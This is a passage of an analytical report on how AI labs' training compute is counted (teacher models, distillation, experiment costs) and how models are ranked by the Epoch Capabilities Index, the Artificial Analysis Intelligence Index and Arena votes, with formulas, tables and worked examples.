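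Bigger training runs probably don't explain all of Astra's strength. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI's loss figures began to improve before Astra. Mowshowitz reads them as showing that GPT-5.2's pretraining was little better than GPT-4's and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing power at once. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help test that account, but OpenAI hasn't published such a graph.

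Epoch AI also thought the whole industry might return to its earlier growth in training compute, but the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, which puts them below even the lower figure for GPT-4.5.

### Teacher models and synthetic data

A lab can make a small model much better by training it on the output of a larger one. In distillation, the small model learns to imitate the larger model, which is called the teacher. A teacher can also write synthetic data, such as worked solutions or programming exercises, for the small model's ordinary training. Either way, the small model benefits from compute that the lab used on the teacher.

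People often quote a cost of about $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. That figure leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used as a "teacher", making V3 partly by distilling it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point this out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, and call the omission of a teacher's training the "distillation loophole". Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, allows the omission, but the European Commission's draft guidelines counted the teacher's training.

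Outsiders seldom know whether a model was trained with the help of a teacher model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception. Dario Amodei has said that its training did not involve any larger or more expensive model, a statement Epoch AI quotes in its list of large models, so there is no teacher's compute to add to its figure. For GPT-5, adding a teacher's compute could reverse the comparison with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI raised the general possibility that a large model could write training data for a smaller one. If GPT-4.5 did this for GPT-5, counting all of GPT-4.5's training compute toward GPT-5 would put GPT-5 above GPT-4.5. Whether OpenAI used GPT-4.5 this way is not public.

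The teacher model may also belong to another company. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Generating those answers took far less compute than training Claude, so MiniMax's total would depend heavily on whether it included Claude's training compute.

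Casper and colleagues would count the queries a developer makes to another company's model, but exempt models and data that anyone can download for free. The exemption is practical for a regulator, since the origins of open models are often poorly documented. In a study of rankings, however, two labs could train identical models with equally large teachers and get very different totals because one teacher was private and the other was open.

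*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a broader count. It includes every computation that could have changed the model, including the training of any AI that wrote some of its data, the training of any AI that wrote data for that one, and so on. It stops only where a person has significantly changed the material. This would close the loophole, but nobody could apply it precisely to a model that learned from the web, where AI-written text is now common. For example, GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence of distillation, because GLM-5 could have learned to do it from web pages.

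### Experiments and failed runs

Labs test ideas on smaller models before committing to a large run, and they never release some of the models they train. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. For the open language model BLOOM, about 63% of the compute went to smaller versions.

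More recent figures for whole companies show a larger gap. Denain and Wu compared each company's research spending with the estimated cost of the final runs, including post-training, for all the models it released. The last column is the product of their figures.

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
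| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research compute as on final runs, well above the range that Cottier and colleagues gave. The two estimates measure different things, though, because a company's research budget also pays for work on future models and for basic research.

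The table is in dollars. The final runs' shares would be higher in FLOP, because experiments waste more chip time through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's final runs achieved twice the utilization of its other research, their 9.6% of spending would have bought about 17.5% of the FLOP.

OpenAI's research spending kept growing while the training compute of its flagship model fell. Epoch AI estimated that spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, and thought that GPT-5 had probably taken more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Both spending estimates rely on reports and projections by *The Information*, a technology news outlet, and Epoch AI calls them quite uncertain. For the 2024 estimate, it also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread some costs over.

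Experiments can make a final training run more productive. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result while other labs invested in better algorithms.

### How the choice of count changes a comparison

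A comparison of two labs' training compute can depend heavily on what the count includes. In a made-up example, a lab called North pretrains a large model that it never releases, uses it to teach a small one, and gives the small one a lot of reinforcement learning. Another lab, South, trains a medium-sized model from scratch. All amounts are in units of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

| Included in the count | North | South | Lab with more compute |
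|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the released model | 2 | 6 | South, by 3 times |
| All training stages of the released model | 4 | 6.5 | South, by 1.6 times |
| All stages and the teacher | 34 | 6.5 | North, by 5.2 times |
| All research compute | 84 | 16.5 | North, by 5.1 times |

If North's model ranks higher, North appears to have built the better model with a third of South's compute when only pretraining is counted. Adding reinforcement learning narrows the difference. Including the teacher model's compute brings North's total to five times South's, so its higher rank looks unsurprising.

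A teacher model's compute is also hard to divide among the models it teaches. If North's large model teaches five small ones, adding its full training compute to each one's total counts the same run five times. Splitting the compute five ways avoids that, but then each small model's figure depends on how many others the lab decided to train.

The choice of measure can also change how real labs rank. MiniMax spent about 1.2 times as much as Z.ai on final runs, but Z.ai spent 1.5 times as much as MiniMax on research compute overall. MiniMax's lead on final runs depends on counting its video models. Without them, its final runs cost only about $17 million, which puts Z.ai ahead on both measures. OpenAI leads on both measures, but its spending goes from 15 times MiniMax's on final runs to 35 times on all research compute.

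How much of a lab's ranking a study attributes to compute, rather than skill, depends on whether it counts only final training runs or all research compute. If a lab runs thousands of experiments to find a better training method, a study based on final runs attributes the gain to the lab's efficiency, while one based on all research compute attributes at least part of it to compute. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less compute in its final run, but OpenAI probably used more when research is included. The broader count is better suited to comparing labs than individual models, because the same experiments may have improved GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and models that OpenAI had yet to train.

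## How models are ranked: composite indices and Arena ratings

Capability, like compute, can be measured in different ways. Claims about which lab leads usually rest on one of three rankings. The ECI and the Intelligence Index, which is published by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, combine benchmark scores in different ways. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by people's votes. The three rankings often differ on which model is first.

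### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI takes its method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Item response theory solves the problem by estimating the students' ability and the papers' difficulty together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to models and benchmarks:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

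$C$ is the model's capability (its ECI). $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale, and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope, or how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, $\alpha(C - D)$ is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, and the predicted score is 72%. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59%. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. This ten-point difference in ECI changes the predicted score by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML.

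The equation is linear in log-odds: $\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \alpha(C - D)$, where $y$ is the score. Log-odds also rise roughly linearly with log compute, so it is natural to plot the ECI against log compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first fitted this equation to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about 20% of the 6,802 scores there would have been if every model had been tested on every benchmark. The method still works because the benchmarks overlap. A model from 2023 and one from 2025 may have no benchmark in common, but models released in between share some with each, so the fit can link them all. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

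Under the current rules, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because models with a wide range of capabilities can score near 0% or 100%. For example, a good model and a much better one could both answer every question correctly on an easy benchmark.

The equation leaves the scale's zero point and units arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On Ho and colleagues' scale, those models were at 1.81 and 2.65, so one of their units is about 24 ECI points. GPT-4.5 was at 2.09, which converts to 136.7, about a point below the 137.6 that Epoch AI later reported from much more data.

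Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects scores for guessing and for known mistakes in the tests. On a test with four choices per question, random guessing would get 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the questions in its three easier tiers, so a raw score of 40% there becomes 70%. Epoch AI also takes each model's best result on each benchmark across effort settings, so a high ECI can partly result from compute spent on answering.

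The ECI fit uses no information about a model's compute, release date or developer, so any correlation between ECI and compute is not built into the index's formula.

Ho and colleagues tested whether a capability score pooled from many benchmarks predicts METR's time horizons better than individual benchmarks do. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. The pooled score gave an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and a median of 0.62 across 18 individual benchmarks. The same check would not be a fair test of the current ECI, because METR's time horizons are now one of its 59 benchmarks.

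The numbers also depend on developers' honesty and priorities. Fourteen of the benchmarks, mostly older ones, rely on results that developers reported themselves. Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards to limit cherry-picking, but it acknowledges that developers can still train for particular benchmarks. It has some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, their models' scores overstate their capability, and a regression would make the models look unusually compute-efficient.

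A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects to treating ECI points as a real unit. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The post compares ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the size of each step, so a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100. The objection matters more for R² than for rankings, because stretching the top of the scale would change how well a straight line fits ECI against log compute but would not change the models' order.

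### How uncertain an ECI score is

To measure the index's uncertainty, Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability up or down until the overall fit became 5% worse. This shows how tightly the data constrain a score, but it doesn't give a probability. Epoch AI later refitted the index on 500 random resamples of the data (the bootstrap method) and reported the range that contained 90% of the results.

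On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI switched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to a Bayesian model. In the announcement, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry wrote that the new method's uncertainty estimates are better justified and that it lets users compare AI models directly. The method starts with a very wide range of possible capabilities and difficulties, then draws thousands of complete sets of values, favouring those that fit the observed scores. An AI model's ECI is its average over all the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

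The Bayesian model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If $\mu$ is the expected score, the typical deviation from it is

$$\text{standard deviation} = 2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1 - \mu)}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. For a benchmark with $\sigma_b = 0.1$, results typically fall about 10 percentage points from the prediction when $\mu$ is 50%, and 6 points when it is 90%. An erratic benchmark then counts for less than a consistent one.

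At the top of the ranking, noise of that size easily hides the differences between models. In the data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that gap predicts a difference of at most 4 percentage points. If each score had independent noise of 10 points, it would take more than 30 such benchmarks to be 95% sure which model was better. With benchmarks as shallow as WeirdML, it would take more than 200, several times as many as the index contains.

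Comparing the intervals of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro is a poor way to judge their order, because much of the uncertainty is shared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because their scores define the scale, and uncertainty tends to grow with distance from them. Epoch AI's September interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scored almost the same as GPT-5, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. Part of the extra width comes from uncertainty about how far the scale stretches above 150, and any error there would move Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in the same direction.

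Treating the September intervals as normal distributions gives a 61% chance that Claude Fable 5 really was the more capable of the two if their errors are independent, and a 74% chance if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The Bayesian method removes the need to guess the correlation, because an analyst can count the share of draws in which one model ranks above the other.

### Specialization

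A single score also assumes that models differ along a single scale of capability. This assumption mostly works. Ho and colleagues' predictions had an average R² of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

The largest prediction errors cluster by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other Claude models did better than expected from their general capability, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark that uses images, several Claude models did worse than expected and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues called this weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on multimodal tasks.

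The weights in a composite index can decide which model ranks first. Suppose one model scores 70 on coding and 50 on images, and another scores 60 and 62. With equal weights, the second leads by 61 to 60. If coding counts for 60%, the first leads by 62 to 60.8. Neither model's training compute has changed, so a ranking by compute can have the same leader as the index under at most one of these weightings.

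Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 may score 160 in mathematics, meaning it does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. But the narrower indices use fewer tests, and Epoch AI accepts a model with as few as two informative benchmarks in a field.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post on LessWrong, replaced the index's single score with four, including one for agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps) and one for fluid intelligence. The extra detail made the results less stable, as four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the estimated dates for AI overtaking various groups of people by months or years.

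### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights for its index in advance instead of estimating them. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index averages nine tests in four categories, with each category worth 25%.

| Category | Test | Content | Tasks or questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 | 15% |
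| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt | Research-level physics | 40 | 10% |
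| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and avoiding false answers | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 1,000 | 10% |

FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam (the source of HLE-Diamond) are also included in the ECI in one version or another, so agreement between the two indices is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Most of the tests are scored as percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts this rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gained 126 Elo points over its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. AA-Briefcase has a 15% weight in the index, so this gain added 0.9 points to the index score.

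Part of the index measures caution more than ability. A third of AA-Omniscience's weight depends on how rarely a model gives a false answer instead of declining to answer. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points below that of Gemini 3 Pro. Under today's weights, an improvement of that size would add 1.9 points to a model's index score even if it answered no more questions correctly. Users benefit from the improvement, but a lab could plausibly achieve it through better post-training rather than a much larger training run.

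A model also doesn't score higher on the index for doing the same work with less computation. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 in September, but Argon generated an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

A higher effort setting can lower a model's score. On the GDP.pdf benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Neon got 33.4% at "high" and 28.0% at "xhigh", the higher setting. Artificial Analysis ranks each setting separately, so Neon's headline result, at xhigh, uses the lower score. Epoch AI takes the best result on each benchmark, so it would have used 33.4%.

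### How first place changed in autumn 2026

Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported on 3 September that Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Argon tied with Astra at the end of the month.

Google took the lead on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Carbon a score of 59, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Levytam, 2026, *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking*). Carbon was best on only four of the nine tests and did not lead in coding or knowledge work. Google had released it only to selected users, so a ranking of publicly available models would have had a different leader.

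Google's lead lasted three weeks at most. By 18 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon was third with 61, one point above Carbon. Astra and Fable also seem to have led the ECI at the time, because Epoch AI's summary of a study published on 17 November names both and says that the participants included the top two models on its index.

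The timing of Google's rise from tenth to first in eight weeks reflects when it chose to release its new models, and isn't evidence that its resources had suddenly grown. Before Argon, it had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its small, fast Flash class. Larger training runs may well explain why the new models were better, but Google would have appeared to get very little from its compute in a snapshot from early September and a great deal in one from late October.

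Small leads on this index could also be due to chance. Half of its weight falls on four tests with between 40 and 132 tasks each. If a model scores around 50%, random variation in which tasks were included gives the index a standard error of up to 1.5 points, excluding any error in AA-Briefcase. Some of this error cancels in a comparison between two models because they take the same tasks. Even so, Neon's one-point lead over Carbon is weak evidence that Neon is more capable.

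Comparisons over time are harder still, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its index. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 57 points in February 2026, but by late September its score had fallen to 30 because the index had become harder. Raschka records the date and index version with each score, and warns that score differences between versions reflect changes in both the tests and the models.

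Scores published only weeks apart may not be comparable. On the company's separate index for coding agents, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 62 points in October to 58 in November, and Carbon fell from 59 to 55, probably because the tests changed. Comparing Neon's November score of 59 with Opus 5.5's October score would put Neon three points behind, but Neon was one point ahead in the November results.

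### From votes to an Arena rating

Arena uses no fixed set of questions. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests, turns the votes into ratings. It gives each model a rating $R$ so that the chance of model A beating model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

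Arena ratings use the same logistic function as the ECI, but a model's rating depends on other models' strength rather than on a benchmark's difficulty. The constant 400 in the Arena formula only sets the units, which follow chess Elo ratings.

Suppose A beats B in 60 votes out of 100, and B beats C in 64 out of 100. Solving the rating equation for the gaps gives 70 points between A and B and 100 points between B and C. Together, these gaps imply that A would beat C 73% of the time, although no one has compared them. With many models, fitting means finding the ratings that make all the observed votes most probable. If C beat A in most of their votes, no set of ratings could match all the results, just as no single score can describe a lab that is strong in code and weak with images.

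In June 2025, Google announced that its latest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had gained 24 points on Arena and led with a rating of 1470. According to the equation, a 24-point gain means that voters would prefer the new version to the old one 53.4% of the time.

A difference that small takes many votes to establish. If the newer version won 53.4% of direct comparisons with the older one, it would take about 800 of them for a 95% confidence interval to exclude a tie. A gap of five rating points would take about 18,500. Arena combines each model's votes against many opponents, so it doesn't need that many for each pair, but models close together in the ranking can still have overlapping intervals.

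Artificial Analysis uses a related method for AA-Briefcase, with AI models as judges. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compare pairs of submissions for quality, and the formula also accounts for differences in the judges' reliability. The company uses three judges to limit any bias towards models from a judge's own family. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style ratings out of the ECI because its method requires scores between 0 and 1.

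Human voters may have their own bias towards long or attractively formatted answers. When Google announced the 24-point gain, it also said it had improved the style, structure and formatting of the model's answers. The rating alone cannot show how much of the gain came from these changes and how much from better reasoning.

Arena tries to correct for this with "style control", which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry equation and estimates how much they affect votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B with much longer answers, and Arena estimates from votes on other models that, between equally good answers, one that much longer wins 55% of the time. The adjustment reduces A's odds of winning from 1.5 to about 1.23 and its lead from 70 points to 36. This may overcorrect, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more useful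 information.

### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that Arena's procedures favoured a few large developers. These companies could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw any scores they did not want to publish. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of 27 results raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. If each version gets 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, its rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest-rated of 27 identical models would be rated about 22 points too high on average. That is nearly as large as the gain Google announced for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

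Private testing is not always misleading. If the versions really differ, releasing the one that voters like best gives the public a better model. If Arena rated the released model only on new votes, the part of the advantage that comes from luck would disappear. Private testing is most misleading when a developer publishes the score from the same test it used to choose the version.

Unequal access to Arena data is harder to correct. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can train on the prompts and votes. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, even limited additional data produced relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts. They also found that Arena removed open models more often than closed ones, and that this made the rankings less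 reliable.

These problems would distort a regression of Arena ratings on training compute. Google and OpenAI have large computing budgets and received a large share of Arena data. If access to that data raises their ratings, a regression that omits access will attribute some of the benefit to compute. Adding a separate effect for each developer would help, but that effect would combine skill at training models with practice at pleasing Arena's voters.

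*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform in long and consequential work. That is too dismissive of the votes, since people can often recognize a correct or useful answer. But Arena voters do typically judge exchanges much shorter than the tasks in newer benchmarks such as AA-Briefcase, where a model may take up to 500 turns and must produce finished files.

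### When the rankings name different leaders

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Arena in June 2025. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, OpenAI's o3 scored higher on the ECI, with 147.1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 145.8. The 90% intervals overlapped, so the difference is not firm evidence against the Arena voters' ranking.

On 19 February 2026, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went straight to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. In Arena's coding ranking, however, it came seventh, according to the newsletter article *Gemini Takes the Lead*. The ECI put it fourth among the models released by that day, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.2 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder published the Artificial Analysis scores of five leading models, and all five also have ECI scores:

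| Model | Artificial Analysis index, February 2026 | ECI, September 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 154.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 155.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 152.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 153.3 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | 146.2 |

The two columns have a rank correlation of 0.87, although different models top them. The gaps between models also differ. GLM-5 trails GPT-5.2 by one point on the Artificial Analysis index but by seven on the ECI, which is about half a year of progress at the recent rate.

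GPT-5.3 Codex leads the ECI but is not among The Decoder's five models, perhaps because Artificial Analysis had not yet tested it. Even without it, the two indices would have different leaders, because GPT-5.2 Pro would then lead the ECI. If Google had carried out the largest training run of any lab that winter, a prediction based on training compute would have been right about the leader on the Artificial Analysis index and wrong about the leader on the ECI.

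## What the data show across all models

Rankings disagree mostly about models that are close together. When training compute differs by a factor of ten or a hundred, the model trained with more compute usually scores higher. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots scores on two benchmarks against estimates of compute. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than $10^{24}$ FLOP barely beat random guessing, and some did worse because they couldn't follow the question format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, they rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but the trend was much noisier.

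At those rates, doubling a model's compute adds about 4 points on GPQA Diamond and 5 on MATH Level 5. The slopes depend on which models are in the sample. Fitting one straight line to all the GPQA Diamond results, including those from models that scored at chance level, would give a shallower slope and might make compute seem to matter less than it does.

Many of the best models are missing from both plots because Epoch AI had no compute estimate for them. One of these, OpenAI's o1, scores far above GPT-4o despite an almost equal pretraining loss, so it would probably sit well above a line drawn through ordinary models. Leaving out such models makes the relationship look tidier than it is.

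Release date matters too. Denain found that DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older models trained with the same amount of compute. A single trend line fitted to models of all ages therefore mixes the effect of more training compute with the effect of better methods.

Researchers noticed this problem early. David Owen, who studied for Epoch AI how well compute predicts benchmark scores, fitted his curves to models from many families at once. Ruan and colleagues saw that as a weakness and gave each family $f$ its own line:

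$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

$S$ is a capability score extracted from standard benchmarks, $C$ is training compute, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are the slope and starting level for model family $f$. One such score captured nearly 80% of the variation across the benchmarks. The linear relationship held even for specialized families such as BLOOM, trained on many languages, and StarCoder, trained mainly on code.

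### Comparing models with the same training recipe

An analyst who ignores the training recipe, meaning the methods and data behind a model, can overestimate the effect of compute. In an invented example, ten times the compute always adds 10 points, and a new method adds 5 points at any level of compute. Two old models with $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP score 20 and 30. Two new ones with $10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP score 35 and 45. The best line through all four rises by 12.5 points per tenfold increase, not 10, because the model with the most compute also had the better method.

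Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this bias with the capability scores that became the ECI. They modelled capability as

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $C$ now stands for capability and $F$ for training compute in FLOP. The slope $k$ measures how much capability rises with compute, and $b$ measures the quality of the training methods. To estimate $k$, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each with four models built to one recipe. The third column below converts $k$ into ECI points, at about 24 points to one of their units.

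| Family | $k$ | ECI points per tenfold compute | Yearly rise in $b$ | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 10 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 11 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 7 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) |

The average slope within model families is 0.168, or about 9 ECI points for ten times the compute. When Ho and colleagues instead fitted one line to every model with a compute estimate, they got a slope of 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24), or about 12 points. If the family average is right, nearly a quarter of the slope across all models comes from newer methods rather than from compute. That share is uncertain because the slope for Llama 2 alone falls within the 95% interval for all models.

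The slope within a model family is also sensitive to how an index scores weak models. Llama 2 7B and 70B trained on the same amount of text, so their compute differs tenfold. In a later Epoch AI table, they have ECIs of 94.5 and 113.6. A least-squares line through all four Llama 2 models in that table rises by 16 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with the 11 points implied by Ho and colleagues' fit. The 34-billion-parameter model scores slightly below the 13-billion one. The uncertainty interval around the smallest model's score is 35 points wide, so both slopes are uncertain.

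The slope for Llama 3.1 differs from the other two, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. They trusted it less but saw no strong reason to exclude it. In Epoch AI's table, the shortfall is between the two largest models. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters, with about nine times the compute, adds 9.6 points, while going from 70 to 405 billion, with about six times the compute, adds only 2.7. This could mean that extra compute raised scores less at that scale. It could also be chance, because the intervals around the two larger models are 14 and 16 points wide.

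### How fast the compute requirement falls

Once $k$ is known, the same equation gives the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If two models are equally capable, then $k \ln F_1 + b_1 = k \ln F_2 + b_2$, and so

$$\frac{F_1}{F_2} = \exp\left(\frac{b_2 - b_1}{k}\right)$$

Ho and colleagues found that $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among models that were the most capable at their release. They left out distilled models because part of a distilled model's capability comes from its teacher's compute. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives 5.9, so the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. A capability that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP one year would take $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ the next. Equivalently, a lab that kept its compute constant would still gain about 7 ECI points a year.

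The range around that estimate runs from 1 (no fall) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope $k$, which affects the result in two ways. If the slope is shallow, bigger training runs explain less of the observed progress, so $b$ must have risen faster. Dividing that larger rise by a smaller $k$ then increases the result again. This is why the slope for Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall and the slope for Llama 2 only a fourfold one.

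Ho and colleagues repeated the estimate in several other ways:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Family slopes, most capable models | 6× | 1–50 |
| Family slopes, models with the best methods (highest $b$) | 9× | 3–40 |
| Slope from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5 |
| Slope from all models, models with the best methods | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40 |
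| Direct comparison of similarly capable models | 10× (median) | 2–400 |

The estimates based on all models have the narrowest ranges, but they have a known bias: their slope is too steep, which makes the yearly fall in the compute requirement too small. Compute and date rose together, so their effects are hard to separate in the regression. Direct comparisons between models need no slope, but they can be very inaccurate when the models came out close together. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute about a month after Grok 4's release. At that monthly rate, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

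A sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is a reasonable but imprecise central estimate. If it is right and good methods spread between labs, a lab that trains six months after a rival needs only about 40% of the rival's compute to match it. Comparing two labs' compute without allowing for release dates could therefore be seriously misleading, even if both FLOP figures were exact.

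The rate may also differ between small and large training runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published recipes and public text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and changes to the model and its training procedure made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient over six years, or just under twice as efficient each year.

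That is much slower than sixfold, but Patel and Han looked only at pretraining, used only public methods, and scored the models on fairly easy tests. Their runs also used a millionth of the compute of a $10^{25}$ FLOP run, and some improvements may help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 at $10^{20}$ FLOP but a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$.

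Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that better methods raise $b$ and leave the slope, $k$, unchanged. If new methods made the slope steeper instead, labs with the most compute would benefit most from them. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption.

### Is the relationship loosening?

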